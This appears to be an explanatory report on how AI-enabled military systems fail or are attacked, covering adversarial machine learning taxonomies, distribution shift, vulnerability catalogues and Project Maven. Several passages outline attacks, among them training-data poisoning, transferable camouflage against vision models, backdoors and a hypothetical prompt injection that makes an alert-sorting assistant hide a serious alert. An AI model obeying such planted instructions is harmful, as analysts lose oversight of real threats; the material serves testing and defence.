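# How AI-enabled military systems are corrupted in the field: degradation, deception and cyberattack

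## What counts as corruption of an AI component

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone video and to steer aircraft that have lost satellite navigation. The AI component of such a system is the trained model, together with the data and software it needs to run. The full AI-enabled system also includes sensors, networks, other software and operators. AI corruption is a broad term for anything that makes the system's results wrong or missing, disables the system or exposes its secrets. Its causes include enemy action and natural conditions such as fog.

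The term comes from the US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. It was written largely before such systems reached the field. In April 2021, 74 of the 80 US Air Force and Space Force projects that used AI were research and development. Ukrainian units now strike targets with more than 70 different systems that use AI and computer vision, according to *Smart weapons*, a 2026 announcement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry wants such software on every front-line drone.

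### From camera to weapon

In a small attack drone that recognises vehicles, for example, the camera turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second. Software then steadies the picture, evens out the brightness and shrinks each frame to the size the model accepts. This preprocessing can lose information before the model receives the frame. A truck 30 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide is 10 pixels long after the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640.

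The model itself is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns pixel numbers into an answer. It learns what a tank looks like from examples, not from a description written by a programmer. People draw a box around each vehicle in a large collection of images and name it, and a training program runs the images through the network. The program compares each answer with the human label, calculates the error and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the next answer slightly closer. After many rounds, the developers stop and copy the result onto the drone, and the weights determine the model's output from then on. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the US Department of Defense's manual for its test teams, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*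 (2025). The weights generally have no straightforward interpretation, so an engineer who opens the file will not find one that stands for "turret".

What the model can recognise therefore depends on its training images. Ukraine's main training set holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. A second Ukrainian collection, for drones that intercept aerial targets, covers different weather and times of day and includes images from both thermal and ordinary cameras. The data are varied because test scores are a poor guide to a model's performance in the field unless its training data resemble field conditions. The National Academies committee wanted the data to be sound, meaning that every sample is a legitimate example of an input, and complete, meaning that the samples cover everything the system could meet. Completeness is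 much harder to achieve, because there are few images of rare events and none of events that have not happened yet.

For each object it detects, the model outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. People choose a threshold for that score. With a threshold of 0.5, the software shows the operator a "truck" that scored 0.6 and drops one that scored 0.4. The network computes the score using what it learned from its training images, so the score is not necessarily the chance that the label is right. A model can give a high score to an object unlike anything in those images. The National Academies committee pointed out that models have no robust way to detect that an input lies outside their training data.

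In the Ukrainian systems, a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack. The software locks on to the chosen target and keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link, but the operator can then no longer correct its errors. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. The pilot, call sign Mex, said he could not have hit it without the guidance system. The system was trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects, and Mex said it adjusts to a car while the drone is still two or three kilometres away.

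Some drones may have no operator step. Ukrainian analysts who examined captured Russian V2U drones found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power for AI software, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. With such a system, no operator could catch a wrong label before the drone struck.

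### Precision and recall

Testers describe a recogniser mainly by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the model detects. Suppose the drone's video contains 100 vehicles. The model reports 80 detections, of which 70 are vehicles and 10 are sheds and haystacks.

precision = 70 / (70 + 10) = 87.5%

recall = 70 / (70 + 30) = 70%

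Plain accuracy is a misleading measure when the thing of interest is rare. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would be right 99.99999% of the time but useless. Most of a drone's video is empty ground, so a detector that never reported anything would also look accurate.

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the operator's side raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the model in the example might report only 55 objects, 52 of them real, which would raise precision to about 95% and lower recall to 52%. The National Academies committee suggested that high precision may be worth the loss of recall when picking targets to strike, while a surveillance mission may need the reverse. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, measured both precision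 and recall on images that the companies supplying its models had never had access to.

Published figures from the field are scarce and tend to include recall or precision, but not both. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the country's Avengers Labs platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in the army's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The 70% is a recall figure, and the ministry does not report precision, so the number of false detections is unknown.

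### The committee's definition

The Air Force's 96th Test Wing and Air Force Materiel Command asked for the National Academies study because they wanted to know whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions and against realistic threats. May Casterline of NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University led the committee, which first met in April 2022 and gathered evidence into early 2023. According to the National Academies, one of its three tasks was to "consider examples of AI corruption under operational conditions and against malicious cyberattacks". Another was to recommend research that might help to detect and reduce such corruption.

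The committee's instructions used the phrase before anyone had settled its meaning. The committee found plenty of literature on attacks against AI but no standard definition of corruption. A definition based on that literature would have covered only part of the task, because operational conditions include weather and worn equipment as well as enemies. The committee used "corruption" for both kinds of problem, although Pentagon testers at the time kept them apart. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) records that Jane Pinelis, a Pentagon official, described two tests at the study's June 2022 workshop, one for robustness to natural disturbances and another for resilience to hostile action.

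The National Academies committee's definition starts from the "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of an AI-enabled system's data, hardware or software. Data means the live video as well as the training images and their labels. Hardware includes the camera and the onboard computer, and software includes the preprocessing code. The definition doesn't list the model's weights separately, although the committee elsewhere names the model among the things that need protection. The weights are numbers in a file, so they fit equally well under data or software.

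Corruption can be deliberate or accidental. The committee's deliberate examples are an enemy who destroys a critical sensor and one who breaks into the server that runs the AI component. Its accidental examples are heavy rain or fog that distorts what a sensor picks up, and a fault in the supporting hardware or software. Because the definition covers the whole system, a smashed camera counts as AI corruption even if the model behind it is intact. The term therefore includes damage that would disable any weapon, with or without AI. The committee accepted this because it thought that conventional threats to software and networks often outweigh the new ones.

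Manipulation counts as corruption only if it has one of the listed effects. The first group is "missing, inaccurate, or misleading results", which can be measured by the drone's precision and recall. If the enemy puts out 20 decoys and the model labels every one a vehicle, reports rise from 80 to 100 with the same 70 correct, so precision falls from 87.5% to 70% while recall stays at 70%. If the enemy instead puts nets over 30 of the vehicles that the model used to find, it reports 50 objects, 40 of them real vehicles. Recall then falls from 70% to 40%, but precision falls only to 80%. Fog over the same 30 vehicles would produce the same figures, so an analyst cannot tell an attack from the weather by these measurements alone.

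Another effect is complete or partial loss of use, as when the computer crashes or the answers arrive too late to matter. The last effect is disclosure, in which the system reveals hidden information about its training or configuration. An enemy who learns which vehicles appear in the training images can also make a good guess at which ones do not.

The committee describes the result of corruption as a decrease in the component's quality, which has to be measured against a baseline. The example drone detects 70 of 100 vehicles on a clear day without interference, so one missed tank is not evidence of corruption. A fall in its detection rate from 70% to 40% is evidence if someone measured the 70% beforehand under comparable conditions.

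### The NIST taxonomy

The US standards agency NIST publishes a narrower and much more detailed classification. The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack happens, and what the attacker controls and knows. NIST intends to update the classification as new attacks and defences appear.

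For models that classify or predict, such as the drone's recogniser, the taxonomy lists three attacker goals. An attack on availability keeps users from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the results the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. These goals correspond closely to the effects in the committee's definition.

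During training, an attacker who controls some of the data, labels, code or weights can poison the model, which changes what it learns. After training, an attacker who can alter what the sensor picks up can attempt evasion, which makes the unaltered model give a wrong answer. Some attacks require only the ability to send inputs to the model and read its answers. An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from none to complete. Researchers study complete knowledge as a worst case, though the National Academies committee doubted that enemies would often get such free access to a fielded Air Force system.

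Vassilev and colleagues leave out two large areas that the committee includes: flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, and attacks that resemble conventional hacking, including those on the computers that run a model. An intruder who breaks into a server and rewrites the model's weights has carried out what NIST classes as model poisoning, but if the same intruder only shuts the server down, that is a matter for ordinary cybersecurity.

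The NIST scheme is broader in one respect, because it adds misuse for models that generate text or images. In misuse, someone gets around the developer's restrictions on a model. The output may then be exactly what that person asked for, neither missing nor inaccurate, so it is hard to see how the committee's definition would apply.

The table uses the committee's categories and marks which cases fall inside the NIST taxonomy. Its third row comes from Project Maven, whose testers found in 2019–20 that an updated vision model performed worse than the version it was meant to replace, and held it back. According to the National Academies, the supplier had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had delivered an update without enough testing.

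| Cause | Part of the system | Example | Effect | In the NIST taxonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Sensor data | Fog distorts the camera image | Wrong or missing results | No |
| Breakdown | Hardware | The onboard computer fails | Loss of use | No |
| Developer's mistake | Model | A supplier delivers a worse version of a Maven model | Wrong or missing results | No |
| Deception | Sensor data | Researchers alter a stop sign, and a model labels it a speed-limit sign | Wrong results | Yes, as evasion |
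| Tampering before use | Training data | An enemy plants images that teach the model a response useful to the enemy | Wrong results | Yes, as poisoning |
| Break-in | Software | An intruder shuts down the server that runs the model | Loss of use | No, as conventional hacking |
| Repeated queries | Model | An enemy sends many inputs and reconstructs training data from the answers | Disclosure | Yes, as a privacy attack |

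### An unchanged model in a changed world

The word "manipulation" fits some of these rows badly, because nobody manipulates anything when fog obscures a camera's view. The committee's example fits, but only just, if fog counts as changing the data on their way into the system, since the camera now records a grey blur instead of a truck.

Failures caused by snow are harder to classify. If a drone's model was trained only on summer images and the drone flies in January, the model may miss vehicles because no training image showed a snow-covered field. The camera still records the scene accurately, and nothing has altered the data, the hardware or the software. Read literally, the definition excludes this case. The National Academies committee does discuss the problem, using the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, but it does so under the general risks of AI,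 before the definition appears. The same passage covers distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use. The causes it lists include dirt on a sensor and an update to the sensor's software, which change the system, and a slowly changing landscape, which does not.

Enemy behaviour also blurs the line between deliberate manipulation and ordinary degradation. A crew that paints its vehicles white for the winter may be trying to hide only from people, but the model misses them too. The Department of Defense avoids the question by using "drift" for any loss of performance that results from a change in the operating environment, even if no one has manipulated the system. The change can be a new mission, an enemy's response to American tactics or something in the world at large.

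The wider reading of "corruption", which includes the snow, seems better. The committee's task included operational conditions, and its list of causes includes weather. A narrow reading would also require a test team to find the cause of a drop in recall before it could say whether the drop was corruption, and the recall figure does not show the cause. The cause still matters for the repair. Someone can wipe a dirty lens in the field, but a model never trained on snow needs new labelled images and retraining.

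## How AI corruption differs from an ordinary software fault

Retraining has no close equivalent in ordinary software repair, where an engineer finds the faulty instructions and rewrites them. A well-documented case of an ordinary software fault in a military system occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when a US Patriot air-defence battery failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile heading for Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. It also wounded 97 people, and no other attack of the war killed as many Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

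### The clock at Dhahran

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the radar first searches its whole beam. Once it detects something resembling a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and processes only the signals from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection.

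The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, but the prediction needed seconds with a fractional part. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

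That is a large error when the target flies at 3,750 miles per hour. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved away from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said a battery could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. That happens after about 20 hours of operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, was watching the Scud on a monitor in an underground bunker and grew worried when it came within about 20 miles of the air base, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).

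The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when the project office obtained Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Its officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit from that figure but did not, because they assumed nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Crews could have removed the error by switching the system off and on every few hours, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

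### Written rules and faulty instructions

A drone whose model recognises vehicles can fail differently from the Patriot. The model might normally give an army truck a score of 0.8, but if the crew repaints the truck in a pattern that was not in the training images, the score might drop to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5 for drawing boxes, the software would then show the operator the truck without a box around it.

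The Patriot's programmers had written down how to calculate the time, so an investigator could find the error by subtracting the computer's answer from the true one. Nobody wrote a rule for recognising the truck, and although a person can say that the picture shows a truck, no formula gives the score that the model should have produced. The Patriot's error also grew at a constant rate, so one measurement from Israel was enough to predict when a battery would fail. A model's score for a green truck gives little indication of its score for a striped one, and testers have to try each new appearance.

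The written rule helped the Army less than it might have, because the Patriot was used in conditions its designers had not planned for. They had expected it to move around Europe, run for a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles two and a half times as fast. A model trained on summer images has a similar problem when it is used in snow.

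The clearest difference between the two cases is whether an investigator can find a faulty instruction. GAO identified particular machine instructions in the Patriot's programs that caused the inaccuracy. An engineer who investigated the missed truck might find that every instruction worked correctly. The low score results from millions of weights acting together on that picture, and no single weight is the mistake. The engineer would find a faulty instruction only if the fault lay in the surrounding software, such as the code that shrinks each frame.

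### Silence, distance and shared weaknesses

A model can be wrong without crashing or displaying an error message, but so could the Patriot, whose computer kept running while the range gate drifted. US commanders had decided against attaching external data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army learned of the drift because the Israelis did use them.

A model's wrong answer can look more convincing than an ordinary software error because it comes with a confidence score. If the drone's software labels the repainted truck a civilian bus, it may show a score of 0.9 beside the label, which doesn't warn the operator that anything is wrong. Patriot crews could have used the number of hours since the last restart as a warning sign, if anyone had told them the limit.

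In the case of the repainted truck, the enemy also changes the scene without touching the drone, its software or its network. The National Academies committee therefore treated this as an addition to the usual ways into a system. An enemy can also exploit an ordinary fault from a distance. Had Iraq known about the Patriot's clock error, it could have aimed at batteries that had been running for more than a day. But Iraq would have had to learn of that specific error and find a battery that had been running long enough, whereas a truck crew controls part of what the drone's camera sees at any time.

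The crew may not even need access to the drone's model. An attack built against an accessible model can often work on another, a property called transferability. The committee warned that this could make some attacks practical even if they seem to require full access to the target. An enemy could test paint patterns against a freely available vehicle detector, choose the most effective one and hope that it also defeats the drone's detector.

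Copies of the same software share its errors, whether or not it uses AI. Every drone with the same weights will tend to miss the repainted truck from the same angle, just as every Patriot with the same program had the same clock drift. AI differs more from other software when products are developed separately. Another air-defence system with separately written code would probably not contain the Patriot's clock error, but AI models from several developers can have the same weakness. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "universal flaws" that can affect many general-purpose AI systems at once. Buying a second recogniser from another company may therefore give less protection than buying a second, separately written clock program.

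### Patching and retraining

A patch replaces particular instructions. The Army's change to the Patriot compensated for the inaccurate time, and GAO confirmed this by performing the key calculations for longer running times. Crews still had to shut a Patriot down for at least one to two hours to install each new version, and the Army modified the software six times during the conflict. The Army also ran an endurance test to check that long running times did not cause other problems.

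To correct the recogniser, developers would add labelled images of repainted trucks and retrain the model. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses to recognise every other vehicle, so it could lower the scores of some green trucks or make the model mistake more sheds for vehicles. In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which parts depend on an altered calculation. They cannot trace the effects of retraining by reading the model's weights, so they have to repeat the old tests along with the new ones.

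The National Academies committee found that performance often falls as developers make models more robust to attack. It said that researchers do not understand this trade-off even on standard test images, and that defences trained on known attacks are not effective against new ones. It also reported that after OpenAI added guardrails against abuse and offensive output to its language model GPT-4, the probabilities the model attached to its answers became a worse guide to whether they were right. The loss was greatest for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8. The example is relevant because drone software uses a similar kind of score to decide what the operator sees, though a vehicle recogniser might not suffer a similar loss.

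### Catalogues of vulnerabilities

Software companies and their customers rely on shared lists of known faults. The standard one is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the non-profit MITRE maintains with backing from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Each record has a unique identifier and typically names the affected versions of a product, so an administrator can tell whether a computer needs an update. A fault like the Patriot's would suit this format because it had a definite trigger and a corrected version of the software fixed it.

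The repainted truck fits much less well. In 2025, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposed two tests for whether a weakness in a model deserves a record. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee. The problem must also be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that almost no model weakness passes either test. By its reasoning, the drone's model processed the picture as trained, and a record would only repeat that recognisers can be fooled. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model with a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger, because the tampered weights are a specific file that users can identify.

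This argument is weaker for a military recogniser than for AI models in general. A drone unit would benefit from learning that one version misses trucks with a certain pattern and the next finds them. NVIDIA also supplies models, and its rule makes whoever builds the application responsible.

Microsoft has published a similar record for Windows Hello, a feature that signs users in by recognising them. An attacker at the computer could impersonate a user by giving the recogniser inputs it did not handle properly. Microsoft listed the affected versions and the updates that fix the problem, but did not say whether the fix changed a model or the software around it. The record falls under CWE-1039, a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which is a companion list of weakness types. The category covers systems that fail to detect or handle inputs designed to make them recognise the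 wrong thing, which would include the repainted truck.

Few CVE records use the CWE-1039 category. GCVE's *CWE-1039* listed six in July 2026, including a chatbot flaw and one in how Cisco security software inspects file transfers. CWE Program's *CWE-1039* describes the category as very abstract and permits its use for real vulnerabilities only after careful review. By contrast, CIRCL, Luxembourg's centre for responding to computer incidents, lists 32 records for prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions planted in its input.

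Attacks on models are rare in the CVE list. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of those described traditional flaws in the software used to build or run AI, and the remaining 670 or so described attacks on models. A specialist list, the AI Vulnerability Database, has only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These counts partly reflect the lists' inclusion criteria, so they are poor evidence that models seldom fail. A rise in CVE records would be just as hard to interpret, because AI tools now find many ordinary software flaws, according to participants at a July 2026 CVE Program forum (CVE Program, 2026).

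The people who run the catalogues have struggled to agree on what to include. When the CVE Program's AI working group asked its members which AI cases deserved identifiers, the answers were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). The group later presented the CVE Board (2025) with a draft guide for organisations that release AI products. The draft concentrates on prompt injection and bugs in the software that loads model files. The group said most problems arise in applications, not in models.

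The CWE list has changed more. The CWE Program added a category for prompt injection and later one for insecure settings in generative models (CWE Program, 2025). Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, lets an entry record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises. According to the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026), the phases of traditional software development did not always match those of AI.

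Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the user had accessed it, both of which developers need to fix a flaw. The researchers consulted 49 experts and built a form for reporting any flaw, even one that involves no attacker and has caused no harm. One submission can go to several developers and databases, which is useful when many models share a weakness.

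The repainted truck would qualify as a flaw under this scheme. An army would be unwise to publish a report of it, since the enemy would learn from it which paint to use. However, the form can produce a report for download without storing or sending it, so armed forces could adopt the format and keep the contents secret.

### The weight of conventional threats

The National Academies committee thought that conventional threats often outweigh the new ones. Conventional threats include software vulnerabilities, insiders, tampered components and attacks that overload a network. The committee considered ordinary hacking the most likely way to gain access to an AI component, because an intruder can then change the training data, alter the weights or falsify the output. Good network security would therefore stop many attacks on models, and the committee thought it would probably stop most of them.

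This was an expert judgement made in 2023 without a count of attacks on fielded systems. Maugeri's figures show about twice as many traditional flaws as attacks on models, but the CVE list is more likely to include traditional flaws, so the figures only weakly support the judgement.

The greater threat also depends on the system. An intruder is probably the greatest danger to a model that analyses intelligence reports on a protected server. A drone's recogniser has to identify enemy vehicles, and the enemy can change their appearance without entering any network. The committee itself noted that camouflage and decoys remain possible when cyber defences are strong.

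### Penetration without a break-in

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system. They traditionally demonstrate success by gaining access, reading protected data or shutting down a service. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose also counting an AI-enabled system as penetrated if an attacker could feasibly make its AI violate an operational objective, even without breaking into a computer.

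They illustrate this with a hypothetical AI assistant that sorts security alerts for human analysts. An attacker places instructions on a web page, and when the assistant later reads the page, it marks a serious alert as harmless. The alert never reaches an analyst, even though the attacker hasn't stolen a password or altered a server.

Under the proposal, a model's mistake counts as a penetration only if testers stated the objective and the attacker's abilities in advance and can show that the attacker's action caused the mistake. Because a model's behaviour can vary, they may need to run many trials and measure a success rate. They also run the system without the attack to establish how it normally performs.

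The drone's objective might be to detect at least 60 of 100 trucks, against an enemy who can repaint the trucks but cannot reach the drone. Testers would film the same trucks before and after painting. If the number detected fell from 70 to 40, the system would count as penetrated. A fall to 65 would show only that the model is susceptible, since the drone would still meet its objective. If fog caused the fall to 40, it would be an ordinary failure, like the Patriot's at Dhahran, because no attacker caused it.

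The result depends heavily on the chosen objective. If the drone had to find only 30 trucks, the same paint would no longer count as a penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are hard to specify, and leave open how much evidence is enough and how to score severity. They suggest that even a low success rate can matter when the consequences are severe.

The proposal also changes what counts as a repair. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against fixing only the input that the testers happened to use. If developers retrained the drone's model only on the paint pattern that fooled it, the enemy could try another. A second type of sensor or a human check might protect against more patterns.

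Defining penetration widely enough to include successful camouflage is useful when a military buyer decides what to test. If testers examine only a drone's radio link and computers, they could approve a system that any crew can defeat with the right paint. Many officers would still find it odd to call camouflage a penetration, since armies hid vehicles long before AI.

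## Loss of accuracy when field conditions change

A drone's recogniser can lose accuracy even if nobody changes a vehicle's appearance, because the scene and the camera change between missions while the recogniser's weights stay the same. Statisticians describe these changes with probabilities, writing x for the input, such as an image, and y for the right answer, such as "tank" or "no tank".

### Types of distribution shift

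A collection of labelled images has a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and right answer. It breaks down in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the probability of image x and object class y occurring together, differs between the field and the training data. P(x) is how likely each image is, and P(y) is how common each class is. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the chance that y is the correct class for image x. P(x|y) describes what objects in class y look like.

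When a model trained on summer images is used in snow, the distribution of its input images, P(x), changes. The probability of each label given an image, P(y|x), stays the same, because a truck in snow is still a truck. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It causes errors because training adjusts the model's weights only to reduce mistakes on the training images and does not ensure correct answers on other images.

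Label shift occurs when P(y), the frequency of each class, changes but P(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. This can happen when a drone moves from a crowded area to an empty one. For example, testers might measure a model's accuracy over a depot where half the images contain a tank, and a unit might then use the model to search farmland where one image in 200 does. The tanks look the same but are much rarer.

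Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability that an image x has the correct label y. Suppose only the enemy has a certain type of tank, and a drone's developers label every training image of it "hostile". If the drone's own side captures 30 of the 100 tanks and sends them into battle, an image of one now shows a hostile tank only 70% of the time. A sharper camera would not help if the captured tanks look the same as the others. The drone would need other information, such as the locations of its own side's tanks.

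These changes need different repairs. Engineers can often correct for a label shift without retraining the model, by raising the threshold or recalculating the probabilities from the new share of targets. Snow requires retraining, and captured tanks require new labels or another source of information. The changes tend to occur together. A unit that moves from desert to jungle meets new backgrounds, different vehicles and a different number of vehicles per image.

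### Rare targets

Label shift can sharply reduce a detector's precision even when its recall and false-positive rate are the same as in testing. For example, a detector might have 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it reports a target in 2 of every 100 images that contain none. The table shows its results on 20,000 images from the depot and 20,000 from the farmland.

| | Depot: half the images contain a target | Farmland: one image in 200 contains a target |
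|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct reports (95%) | 9,500 | 95 |
| Images without a target | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| False reports (2%) | 200 | 398 |
| Precision | 9,500 / 9,700 ≈ 98% | 95 / 493 ≈ 19% |

Recall is 95% in both places. Precision falls because the farmland has so many empty images that 2% of them outnumber the real targets. If π is the share of images that contain a target, the general formula is:

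precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π))

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.5% for half the reports over the farmland to be right. A higher threshold might achieve that, but the detector would then miss more of the 100 targets.

Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Project Maven's software still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. At that rate, the share of detections that are correct depends on how densely the real targets are spread. If 20 tanks stood in one square kilometre and the software found them all, 20 of its 30 detections would be right. If the same 20 tanks were spread over 100 square kilometres, only 20 of 1,020 detections would be right.

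### Dirt, seasons and software updates

A film of dust on a lens scatters light and reduces the contrast between a truck and the road. The truck's score might slip from 0.8 to 0.6 as the dust builds up. If the threshold is 0.5, the operator sees the same box around the truck until the score drops below 0.5 and the box disappears. Across many vehicles the loss is gradual, because small and distant vehicles drop below the threshold first. The National Academies committee called detecting such gradual shifts a major challenge.

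Manson told The Wire China that a single drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat that has only one camera. A boat with several lenses is less vulnerable, so the problem is partly due to the boat's design.

Seasons change the background more slowly. Leaves fall and uncover vehicles that were partly hidden in the model's earlier images, and the low winter sun casts long shadows. A model trained on one summer's images may lose accuracy from October onwards and recover in spring without any repair. A team that tested it only each June would miss this decline.

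An update to the camera's software can suddenly change every image. A new version might sharpen edges, compress the video more heavily, or switch a thermal camera from showing hot objects as white to showing them as black. An operator adapts within seconds and may even prefer the new picture, but the model now receives different pixel values for the same truck, and its weights were fitted to the old ones. The committee warned that even a little extra sensor noise, invisible to a person, can cause a model to make errors.

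Better equipment can cause a shift too. Kate Bondar of CSIS said in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that most of Ukraine's visual data came from cheap analogue cameras, and that a model cannot learn fine distinctions from that data, such as telling a soldier from a civilian. A model trained on grainy video might also do worse than expected when a manufacturer fits a sharper camera, at least until the developers retrain it.

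### High scores for unfamiliar objects

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the model's scores dropped with it. Often they don't, and the reason lies in how the software calculates them. Suppose a simple model can choose between "truck", "tank" and "artillery", and the camera sees a combine harvester, which never appeared in its training images. The network calculates a raw number for each label, say 4 for truck, 1 for tank and 0 for artillery. A standard formula called softmax then turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

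score for "truck" = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

The score of 0.94 means that "truck" fits much better than the other two labels. No step in the calculation compares the harvester with the trucks in the training images, so it can score high without resembling them. Developers can add a "none of these" label, but the network has to learn it from examples too, and those may not include harvesters.

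The network's raw truck score can even be higher for an unfamiliar object than for a real truck. If the network has learned to raise the score for large wheels and a boxy cab, a harvester with larger wheels and a boxier cab may score higher than any truck did. The score alone does not show that an object is unfamiliar, but engineers can add separate checks for this.

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that had performed well under perfect conditions, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its developers had trained it on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. When testers switched to a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time but "was confident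 that it was right 90 percent of the time", Simpson said.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The test changed the sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Defense One's account also omits the number of images and the accuracy under the original conditions. The test is good evidence that scores can stay high while accuracy falls sharply, but it is little help in estimating how often that happens.

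According to the article, the Air Force could not easily collect better data because few people can film Russian or Chinese missiles from whatever angle they choose, as carmakers can with pedestrians. Armed forces may have many overhead images of a weapon and almost none from the side. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones.

Makers of military software sometimes present a model's scores as if they measured accuracy. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. Hipp showed pictures of Russian vehicles with a percentage above each, lower for distant vehicles and up to 90% for some near ones. These look like confidence scores, which would show how often the model is right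 only if someone had checked them against known answers in similar conditions.

### Project Maven from the desert to the snow

Project Maven provides the longest public record of a military image-recognition system in changing conditions. Its first models were deployed in Somalia in 2017, where they labelled clouds as flying school buses. The software assessed each video frame separately, so a box around an object would appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Manson said in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that this flickering distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the system. In Afghanistan the next year, the models mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

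Accounts of this early period seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% a week after combat trials began, while Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be right if the 80% was recall, the share of real objects that the model found. A model that found 80 of 100 real objects and also flagged 100 bushes and rocks would have 80% recall, but 56% of its detections would be wrong.

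The models improved in dry country but failed again elsewhere. Success rates of 70% in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models could not recognise Russian tanks or pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked.

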